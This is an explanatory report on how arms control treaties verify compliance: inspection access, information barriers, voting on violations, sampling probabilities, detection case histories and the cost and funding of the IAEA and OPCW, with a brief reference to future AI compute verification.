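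Brazil worked out a similar arrangement with the IAEA for its enrichment plant at Resende in 2004. It put screens around the centrifuges to hide their design but let inspectors see the pipes that carried uranium in and out, so they could still check the material. This approach depends on inspectors being able to measure what they need from outside the hidden area, so it works less well when the evidence is inside.

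States can also reject individual inspectors whom the IAEA proposes. This lets a state keep out someone it suspects of spying, but also the inspectors who know most. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country, according to the agency's Director General. The agency protested but could not send them. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this power for challenge inspections by letting a state reject names from the general list in advance, but not once the organisation has picked a team.

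Inspectorates also have confidentiality rules. IAEA staff must keep what they learn secret even after they leave. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, has a commission to settle disputes about leaks. An international organisation can dismiss an employee who leaks, but only a state can imprison them. Staff rules also can't stop outsiders from stealing information. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

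Another protection is an instrument that gives only a yes or no answer. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a full reading taken near a warhead would reveal a lot about the design. Engineers can put the detector and a small computer in a sealed box, known as an information barrier. The computer compares the reading with agreed limits and turns on a green or a red light, and nobody sees the reading itself.

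Both sides then have to trust the box. The host may fear that it secretly stores the reading, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take apart. The inspectors can't take home the box used for the measurement, because the host would worry that its memory still held the reading.

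### Warheads and inspectors from states without them

Nuclear warheads raise a legal difficulty as well. Under the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else make such weapons, and the other parties promise not to seek or accept such help. If a Norwegian inspector learned how a British warhead worked, both countries might be in breach. A disarmament treaty with many parties therefore can't simply send a mixed team to watch technicians dismantle a warhead, even though most parties would want some proof that it had been done.

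Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles, so no real British secret was at risk. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors couldn't see the bomb's insides, so they followed its container from room to room, using seals and radiation measurements to check that nobody had replaced or removed anything. Engineers from the two countries also built prototypes of an information barrier.

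The exercise suggested that inspectors from a non-nuclear state could follow an object through dismantlement without learning its design. The test was easier than a real treaty would be, because neither side had a reason to cheat. It also did not settle how inspectors would know that the object was a real warhead. A green light may show that a container holds plutonium of a certain kind and quantity, but an object could contain such plutonium without being a warhead. The United States and Sweden later joined the work, and the four countries held a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017.

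### Who rules on a violation

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission could decide something only if both governments agreed, so the accused state could always block a finding against itself. The INF Treaty had a similar commission. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. The commission discussed the accusation in 2016 and 2017 without settling it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The United States didn't need a ruling to leave, because it believed its own intelligence and could respond alone.

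In a many-party treaty, a board or council usually votes on compliance. On 10 June 2026 the IAEA's board adopted a resolution on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The resolution repeated the board's June 2025 finding that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran could not block either decision.

The board's finding did not lead quickly to action. A year later, members said only that they stood ready to address the "timing and content" of the report that the IAEA's statute requires them to send to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response. So in a larger treaty, an accused state no longer has an automatic power to block action, but it may have an ally that can.

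Voting rules can also favour either the accuser or the accused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote to stop it, so an accused state would need 31 votes to block it. The nuclear test ban treaty requires 30 of 51 council members to vote in favour, so 22 members could prevent an inspection by abstaining. The chemical weapons rule makes inspections easier to start, but also makes it easier for a rival to use one for spying.

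### Iraq: spies among the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments, including that of the United States, which was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein.

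The CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup against Saddam Hussein, according to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Inspectors could therefore hardly investigate the weapons programmes without learning about Saddam's security. Almost all of Iraq's obstruction involved sites like the palaces and that office.

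Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting himself. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly as UN staff, which made them less dependent on their own governments but couldn't guarantee that none was a spy.

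Coe and Vaynman argue that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the strictest inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The first claim is plausible, but the second assumes that the United States wanted to remove Saddam mainly because of the weapons. By 1998, removing him was official American policy in its own right. Even so, Iraq's case shows that a common inspectorate does not protect the inspected state if a powerful member can use the inspectorate for its own purposes.

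### Syria: findings that some members rejected

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Chemical attacks continued, and the OPCW sent teams to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons. The teams had no authority to say who was responsible.

A separate investigation by the UN and the OPCW did have that authority, and in 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting, 82 to 24, to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one at Douma in 2018 that killed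 43 people. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

Russia and Syria rejected the findings and accused the OPCW of serving Western governments. Internal OPCW documents about Douma that leaked in 2019 gave them some support, as one cast doubt on whether gas cylinders at the scene had fallen from aircraft. Two former inspectors also disputed the official account. An OPCW inquiry concluded that the two men had broken confidentiality rules and lacked access to later evidence. The organisation may well have been right about Douma, but most governments could not examine all of its evidence, and the secrecy that protected witnesses also made the doubts harder to answer.

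The votes let the OPCW reach findings that a two-party commission could never have reached, but did not persuade the states that had voted no. Russia kept defending Syria until the Assad government fell in December 2024. Syria's new authorities have since let OPCW teams visit former weapons sites.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites but had not returned to the bombed ones. Iran ended the Cairo agreement after the board adopted another critical resolution on 20 November. Iran's foreign minister said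 the resolution had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again. By June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, according to the IAEA Director General's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which has the same title as the board's resolution. They had no access to ten other facilities that the 2025 attacks had left undamaged. The agency also could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was. It estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg enriched to 60% when the 2025 attacks began. That is more than ten significant quantities, and inspectors should check such material monthly.

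Iran says inspections would help its enemies plan the next attack. In November it asked the IAEA's board whether demands to inspect the bombed sites were anything other than "an attempt to gather intelligence for a renewed attack", according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) adds that Iran fears inspection data could reach the United States, which sits on the board.

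The fear is reasonable, because inspectors need to know where the uranium is, and so would anyone who wanted to bomb it. In November 2025 the board asked the Director General to include the uranium's locations in his reports, which do not stay secret for long. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the news agency saw the confidential November 2026 report on the day the IAEA sent it to members. The report said that the IAEA still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

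Other facts fit Iran's argument less well. Inspecting an undamaged reactor at a known location would give an attacker little new information. The IAEA had also offered to start with the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran instead of at the site. And Iran ended the Cairo agreement in response to a resolution, not an attack, which suggests that it also uses access as a bargaining tool. Iran may also be hiding something. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where it had stored highly enriched uranium. But a state might move its uranium and keep inspectors away either because it feared bombing or because it was building a bomb.

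Diplomacy has not restored access. In June 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that a deal between the United States and Iran provided for inspections, but Iran's deputy foreign minister had just said that none were planned (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). In August Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that inspectors could not visit bombed sites until there was an agreed procedure for wartime conditions (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In November Eslami accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026).

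That month Iran also told the agency that it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards but that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). At the end of November it was still rejecting demands for inspections and wanted the strikes condemned, according to ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

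Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, but the IAEA cannot prevent such attacks. The agency could try to confirm how much uranium Iran has without telling the board where it is. Iran would still have to trust inspectors not to pass on the location, and the United States and Israel would have to accept the agency's figure without seeing the evidence.

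## Setting the chance of catching a violation

Inspectors who gain access can rarely check everything a state has declared, so they check a sample. Planners can calculate fairly precisely how likely that sample is to expose a false declaration. No comparable formula exists for undeclared sites, where states have committed many of the best-known violations.

### Checking a sample of what a state declares

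Suppose a state declares *N* items, of which *r* are false, and an inspector checks a share *f* of them at random. Each false item has a chance of 1 − *f* of escaping the check. If the items escape independently of one another, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *f*)ʳ, so

chance of finding at least one false item ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)ʳ

If 5 containers out of 100 are empty, an inspector has to open about 37 for a 90% chance of finding an empty one. The formula slightly underestimates the chance because inspectors don't open the same container twice, and the exact chance with 37 checks is 90.7%. For the same 90% chance, the inspector would have to open 90 containers if only one were empty, but about 11 if 20 were empty.

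The IAEA uses this kind of calculation both to plan inspections and to evaluate them afterwards, according to Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022). They call an item "defective" if someone has removed material from it. Inspectors don't know *r*, so the agency assumes enough defective items to yield a significant quantity, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. For plutonium that is 8 kg, so if each container holds 2 kg, a thief has to empty four. Inspectors then need to check 44 containers out of 100 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four.

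The agency's usual formula assumes that all the items in a group weigh the same, which is seldom quite true (Jaech and Donoho, 1989, *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*). If a few of the containers hold 4 kg, the thief can empty two of those, and the same 44 checks have only a 69% chance of finding either of them. The thief could also take a little from many containers, which leaves more defective containers to find, but inspectors need better instruments to detect them. If the instruments detect a defective item only 80% of the time, the 37 checks in the first example have about an 83% chance of finding one.

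The same reasoning applies to New START's ten yearly visits to bases for deployed weapons. If 10% of the other side's warhead counts had been false and each visit had tested one count at random, the chance of finding a false one would have been 65% in one year and 88% in two. If only 2% had been false, the chance in one year would have been 18%. These chances were probably good enough for a treaty between two countries with large arsenals.

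None of this helps with undeclared sites, because they are not on the list inspectors sample from. If the list is otherwise accurate, *r* is zero. A state that can choose how to cheat will also tend to choose the way inspectors are less likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of secret factories, raising the 90% to 99% achieves almost nothing. Checks at declared sites still matter, because without them the state could avoid the expense of a secret factory and take what it needed from a declared one.

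### What more parties do to the odds

The figures in this example are invented. Each year, each party has a 2% chance of cheating, independently of the others, and a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. Inspectors can make 120 checks a year. Each party declares 100 items, and a party that cheats falsifies five of them.

| Parties | Chance that at least one cheats in a year | False alarms a year | Checks per party | Chance of catching a given cheat |
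|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.02 | 60 | 99% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.1 | 12 | 47% |
| 60 | 70% | 0.6 | 2 | 10% |

With sixty parties, somebody is probably cheating in any given year, and the inspectors will probably miss it. To have a 90% chance of catching each cheat, they would need 2,220 checks a year, compared with 74 for two parties. Concentrating the 120 checks on a few parties helps only if inspectors have some idea where to look. If they picked three parties at random and checked 40 items in each, they would have only about a 5% chance of catching a given cheat.

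With sixty parties instead of two, false alarms rise from one every 50 years to one every 20 months. An individual alarm is still just as believable, because if the system catches half of all violations, about half the alarms are true in either treaty. But sixty parties have to deal with more than one alarm a year, while two can expect one every 25 years. A common inspectorate therefore needs a routine for clearing up suspicions, whereas two governments could perhaps improvise.

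The example exaggerates the effect of the number of parties because it gives every party the same number of items and the same temptation to cheat. If only ten of the sixty have anything to inspect, the inspectors can make 12 checks on each. States also don't decide independently whether to cheat. One that suspects its neighbour of cheating may start cheating too, so violations may come in clusters.

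### More records and more watchers

More parties also provide more information. If one state reports selling 80 tonnes of a chemical to another, and the buyer reports importing 50, the 30-tonne difference has to be explained. Inspectors can find this gap without visiting a site, and it may lead them to a factory that the buyer never declared. With two parties, there is only one pair of states whose trade records can be compared, but with sixty there are 1,770. In a two-party treaty between rivals, the suppliers are often outside the treaty and don't have to report anything.

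But many of those 1,770 pairs trade nothing relevant, and records often disagree for innocent reasons. One country may count a shipment in December and the other in January, or they may have different rules for mixtures. Matching also fails if buyer and seller both want to hide the sale.

More parties can also mean more satellites and more intelligence services. If one watcher has a 5% chance a year of spotting a secret factory, 59 independent watchers with the same chance would together have a 95% chance. In practice, most states have no spy satellites, and allies often share the same sources. With five capable, independent watchers, the chance is about 23%. A watcher that spots something may also keep quiet to protect its source.

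As the number of parties grows, random checks are spread more thinly if the budget stays the same, but there are more leads. Which effect is stronger depends on what states are hiding and whether anyone passes the leads to the inspectors.

### How violations came to light

Five well-known cases give some idea of what has worked.

| Violation | Type of treaty | What exposed it | Time to discovery |
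|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | many-party | a defector, then satellite images and inspections after a war | about ten years |
| North Korea's false plutonium declaration | many-party | inspectors' samples | a few months after the declaration |
| Iran's secret enrichment work | many-party | an exile group, then inspectors' samples | about seventeen years |
| The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | two-party | satellites | one to two years after construction began |
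| Russia's 9M729 missile | two-party | American intelligence | up to five years after the first flight tests |

Iraq began its secret enrichment programme in the early 1980s, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors saw only the buildings that held declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. An Iraqi defector described the enrichment equipment that spring, American satellites tracked it as Iraq moved it, and in June inspectors photographed it on trucks while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Without the war, the programme might have stayed hidden for longer.

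Inspectors did much better in North Korea. In May 1992 its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Plutonium changes slowly as it ages, so laboratories can estimate when someone separated it. Within months, the IAEA's samples indicated several operations over about three years, which meant that North Korea might have more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images then showed two places where it seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993, and North Korea refused. Sampling had worked because North Korea let inspectors into the plant where it had separated the plutonium.

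In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Western intelligence services may have known already. Iran had been working on centrifuges since 1985. It had said it had never enriched uranium, but in 2003 inspectors' swabs picked up enriched particles, and Iran then admitted testing centrifuges with uranium. Trade records might have given an earlier warning. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, but China did not join the nuclear non-proliferation treaty until 1992. Iran acknowledged the purchase only in 2003.

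The Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty, which required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. This one was more than 700 km from the nearest border. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, report that Soviet leaders apparently decided to build it in 1979, that construction started in 1981 or 1982, and that American intelligence found it in July 1983. One of its two buildings eventually stood about 80 metres tall. Analysts had no particular reason to search that part of Siberia, and satellites took a year or more to find the radar despite its size.

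Such radars took five to seven years to build, so the United States still had time to respond. However, the prospect of detection had not stopped the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues think Soviet leaders expected the United States to notice the radar but believed they could tolerate any response. The Soviet Union said for years that the radar tracked spacecraft. Its foreign minister eventually called the radar "a clear violation", according to Ford's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), and the Soviet Union began to dismantle it.

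The 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, was much harder to recognise. Ford, then a senior US arms control official, writes that Russia was probably developing it by the mid-2000s and began flight tests in 2008. The United States raised it with Russia in May 2013 and declared it a violation of the INF Treaty in 2014. American officials later said that Russia had tested the missile over a long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and over a shorter range from a mobile one. Neither test alone looked like a violation, so analysts had to work out that both involved the same missile. Inspectors could not help, because inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. Koch and colleagues note that this end date had seemed late enough when the two governments negotiated the treaty.

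The two-party violations came to light sooner on average, but the number of parties may not be the reason. An 80-metre radar is easier to find than a centrifuge under a roof. The United States also watched Iraq and Iran with the same satellites it used against the Soviet Union, and it still took years to learn what those two countries were doing. The comparison also leaves out any violations that nobody has found. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) mentions the failure to detect Libya's weapons programmes, which the IAEA learned about in detail only after Libya decided to give them up in 2003.

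The many-party cases show how inspectors and intelligence can help each other. In Iraq and Iran, inspectors learned from defectors, exiles and satellite images where to look, then collected physical evidence that satellites could not. In North Korea, inspectors found the discrepancy first.

### Suspicion without proof, and a false alarm

Inspectors can suspect a violation for a long time without being able to prove it, as happened in Syria. Soon after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, the OPCW's experts found gaps and contradictions in its chemical weapons declaration, and for years they reported that they could not consider it accurate and complete. They could not find most of what was missing while the Assad government was in power.

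Syria's new government has been more helpful. By March 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 places in a year and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). In June the government added sites, materials and munitions to the old declaration, confirming the inspectors' doubts, according to the Syrian human rights group SNHR. At the end of that month, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. Some of the proof therefore came about twelve years after the first suspicions, and only because the government had changed.

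The worst false alarm came from national intelligence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, saying that it still had forbidden weapons. UN inspectors had made hundreds of visits in the previous four months and found no stockpiles. *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* recounts that an American-led search after the invasion found none either. It also reports that a US commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong". The inspectors' failure to find weapons was already good evidence before the invasion, but it could not convince governments that believed Iraq was hiding them somewhere else.

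### Why states seldom ask for challenge inspections

A challenge inspection can target undeclared as well as declared places. Chennery and colleagues find that common bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms in the Alva Myrdal Centre's data. But these figures count what treaties provide for, and a state may never use a right that a treaty gives it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest example. It had 193 parties in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Yet no party requested a challenge inspection, or an investigation of alleged use under the convention, between its entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The convention doesn't allow the OPCW's staff to start an investigation without a request, as the OPCW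 repeated to member states in October 2025 (OPCW 2025). IAEA staff, by contrast, can act on their own initiative in states with an Additional Protocol.

Tucker (2002) notes in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years but never asked for an inspection. Tucker expected politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear of a retaliatory request to influence any decision to ask. An accuser may have to reveal how it knows which building to inspect, and the accused can respond by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's military plants.

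The accuser may also end up worse off if inspectors find nothing. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a factory is making nerve agent, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if it were. The inspectors then have only a 40% chance of finding proof. If they find nothing, the government should still think the factory more likely guilty than not (0.4/0.6, or about 67%), but most other governments will probably consider the matter closed.

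Having many parties also gives each one some reason to wait for another to request an inspection, because the accuser faces the political consequences alone, while all 193 parties benefit if the inspection exposes a violation. Under New START, the only government that could request an inspection was also the one that would benefit from it. A visit under the yearly quota also did not imply an accusation, which helps explain why both sides used nearly all their inspections in the first year. The comparison is not entirely fair, because New START inspections went only to declared facilities.

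Governments had strong reasons to use the challenge procedure in Syria, but they avoided it. UNIDIR (2023) suggests that they feared the political risks and worried that a botched first attempt would damage the procedure. They had an easier option from 2013, when the OPCW's council told inspectors to visit any site that a member linked to Syria's weapons programme. The council had no power to stop these inspections, yet no member ever named a site. The OPCW instead sent special missions that Syria had agreed to, which got inspectors into the country but made their work depend on what Syria, and later Russia, would support.

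In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites a week after the chemical attack on Douma. Greengarden (2020) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection, since they evidently knew which sites they suspected. One of the sites, the Barzah research centre, had already passed two OPCW inspections. But Syria had more than five weeks' warning of the first, which it had postponed on security grounds, and inspectors had not seen every area. A challenge inspection would have been faster, but it might still have proved little, because the suspected weapon was chlorine, which industry uses widely, and keeping a drum of it in a laboratory is not in itself a violation.

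Long disuse also creates practical problems. At the end of May 2025, 51 parties had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies the team could use. The organisation still trains for challenge inspections and has sent other kinds of missions to countries including Britain, Germany and Ukraine, so it has relevant experience. But if a team has to arrange entry points and radio frequencies after an inspection is requested, the host has more time to hide the evidence.

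The unused right may deter some violations, since a state planning one can't be sure that nobody will request an inspection. After 28 years without a request, though, the state could reasonably expect that nobody will. A new treaty could give each party a small quota of visits to places of its choice, with no accusation needed, or let the inspectorate pick some undeclared places itself. Both options would make a visit less insulting, but they would intrude more on states that comply.

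### How much detection is enough

A rough answer comes from looking at the choice as the cheat would. If a state gains *G* from undetected cheating and loses *L* if caught, and *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the loss from being caught (*L*) is four times the gain from succeeding (*G*), a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation, but if the loss is only a quarter of the gain, the chance has to reach 80%. A treaty whose members respond slowly or weakly therefore needs better inspectors to achieve the same deterrence. However, nobody knows *G* or *L* for another government, and a state may expect to be caught and still think the loss acceptable, as in the Krasnoyarsk case.

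Governments have mostly set the chance of catching a violation by bargaining. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, and Moscow also had to consider what inspectors might see on the way to the sites.

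The sampling formula illustrates what the two governments were arguing about. Suppose Soviet territory produced 100 unexplained tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would have had a 14% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits about 30%. If better seismometers could identify 80 of the tremors as earthquakes, 20 would remain. By exact calculation, three visits would then have had a 60% chance, and seven about 92%. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that better seismology could have raised the chance of catching a test more than the four disputed inspections would have.

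The two governments never agreed on an inspection quota, and they disagreed on other points too. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they expected to detect violations without inspectors. It left underground testing legal.

Better instruments would not necessarily have produced agreement. Daley recounts that opponents of a full ban could assume it was easy to muffle a test in an underground cavity, and call any remaining risk unacceptable. Supporters could point to the difficulty of digging the cavity unnoticed. Both sides had technical arguments, but they could not decide how much risk to take from the evidence alone. In a treaty with sixty parties, each government must make that judgment itself, and a standard that satisfies the most suspicious member may require more access than the most secretive one will allow.

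## Estimating cost and staff

Every extra check costs money, so the chance of catching a violation depends partly on the budget. The IAEA spent €162 million from its regular budget on safeguards in 2023, plus €28 million from voluntary payments, and had 848 safeguards staff. Its newest budget, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026.

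The table divides these totals by the number of states, sites and verifications. The 2026 row uses the latest available counts, which are 190 states, about 1,380 sites and about 3,000 verifications. The two-party rows have no dollar figures because the American inspection agency worked on several treaties at once, so a total for one treaty would depend on how accountants divided the shared costs. Inspector-days are easier to compare.

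| System | Total a year | Per inspected party | Per site | Per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards, 2023, regular budget | €162 million | €853,000 | €119,000 | €52,000 |
| IAEA safeguards, 2023, with voluntary payments | €190 million | €1 million | €139,000 | €61,000 |
| IAEA safeguards, 2026, regular budget | €171.4 million | €902,000 | €124,000 | €57,000 |
| IAEA field time, 2023 | 14,302 days | 75 days | 10 days | 4.6 days |
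| New START, American visits to Russia | 900 days | 900 days | 26 days | 50 days |
| INF Treaty, American inspectors at Votkinsk | 10,950 days | 10,950 days | 10,950 days | continuous |

The New START row assumes 18 visits, each by a full team of ten and lasting five days including travel. The Votkinsk row assumes that all thirty inspectors were there all year.

On these assumptions, a New START inspection took about eleven times as much inspector time as an IAEA verification. New START still took far fewer days in total than the IAEA's work because it involved so few visits. Keeping people at a factory gate took much more staff time. The Americans at Votkinsk spent about three-quarters as many days at one plant as the IAEA spent in the field worldwide in 2023.

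The IAEA's averages are poor guides to marginal cost. They include spending on laboratories, analysts and satellite images, so one more visit to a plant would cost much less than €57,000.

### What the totals leave out

The IAEA figures omit verification's share of the agency's general administration, which has its own budget of €94.6 million for 2026. Dividing that budget among the agency's programmes in proportion to their size would add about €47 million to the cost of verification, bringing it to roughly €219 million.

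The missing costs are larger for two-party treaties. The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to carry out the INF Treaty. According to *22 USC 2595*, the work included conducting inspections in eight countries, escorting foreign teams in the United States, and running the monitoring site in Russia. The US Government Manual's *On-Site Inspection Agency* (1996) shows that the agency later took on START, the CFE Treaty and others. So the United States could spread the cost of one trained staff over several treaties, much as the IAEA spreads its costs over many states.

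The agency's own budget would not have covered the full cost of verifying the INF Treaty. According to GAO's *Arms Control*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, many other departments had to interpret the treaty and judge Soviet compliance. The agency was also part of the Defense Department, which supplied its administration and logistics. The US Congress thought this arrangement was efficient, but it makes the full cost harder to determine.

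Satellites and intelligence are probably the largest omission. The United States spent roughly $100 billion on intelligence in 2023. If 1% of that went to monitoring treaties, it would be $1 billion, about five times what the IAEA spent on safeguards. A treaty adds little to this cost for the United States, which would run most of these systems anyway, but a state without satellites would have to pay for them or do without.

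The inspected side has costs too. A New START inspection took up the time of the host's escorts and missile crews, and a nuclear plant needs staff to keep accounts and accompany inspectors. These costs could be much higher for AI if inspectors had to interrupt a training run. Stopping a cluster of 290,000 chips, about what a run of 10²⁷ operations needs, would cost nearly $14 million a day if an hour on each chip were worth $2. Inspectors who can work without stopping the machines would therefore save far more than they cost.

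### Who pays, and who pays late

Under a two-party treaty, each government pays its own inspectors, and the host usually covers some local costs. If one government cuts its inspection budget, it makes fewer inspections, but the other can keep inspecting.

A common inspectorate depends mainly on assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues based on a United Nations scale. The IAEA received €423.3 million this way in 2024, according to its accounts.

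At the IAEA, the largest payers have caused more trouble than the small states that people usually worry will free ride, or leave others to pay for inspections that benefit everyone. The United States and China together owe 45% of the agency's budget, roughly $250 million a year, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026). The other members owe an average of about 0.3% each. The agency can manage if one of these members pays late, but not if both the United States and China do.

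The problem has recurred several times. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* describes a crisis in September 2023, when members owed more than €200 million and 44% of them were in arrears. Grossi said then that the only similar episode had been in 1995. Payments recovered in 2024, but by November 2025 the agency again had what the EU (2025) called a "serious liquidity situation". An automated news summary by AllMind AI put the overdue contributions at roughly €135 million.

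That figure fits the later accounts. In May 2026 the EU (2026) reported that €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. The following month Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reported that more than half of the members had not yet paid for the year. Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as ongoing in September.

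The only penalty for late payment is that a member more than two years in arrears loses its vote, so a large payer can be a year late every year without penalty. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour" and warn that they may influence what the agency does. If a few states pay for everyone, as Dai thinks they may, they gain a way to put pressure on the inspectors.

Voluntary payments carry the same risk, since a donor chooses what to fund. They are also unreliable. The IAEA's voluntary income across all its activities fell by 11.4% in 2024.

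A bigger reserve would help with short payment delays. The IAEA's staff have proposed raising the agency's Working Capital Fund to about €37 million, one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU supports this. That would cover one month's spending, but the debts outstanding from 2025 came to more than three months' spending.

The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is in similar trouble. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid in full (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. The pause may affect the destruction of munitions in Syria, where the OPCW had finally gained the access it wanted.

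### How inspections can get cheaper

A common inspectorate can reduce its work in a state it has come to know well. Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA's lighter regime for states with the broader conclusion, inspectors can check the used fuel at some power reactors once a year instead of every three months.

The agency saves visits only after several years of making extra ones. Suppose a state has ten reactors that inspectors each visit four times a year, for a total of 40 visits a year. Reaching the broader conclusion takes 20 extra visits a year for five years, after which one visit a year to each reactor is enough. The agency has then made 100 extra visits and saves 30 a year, so it breaks even just over eight years after it started.

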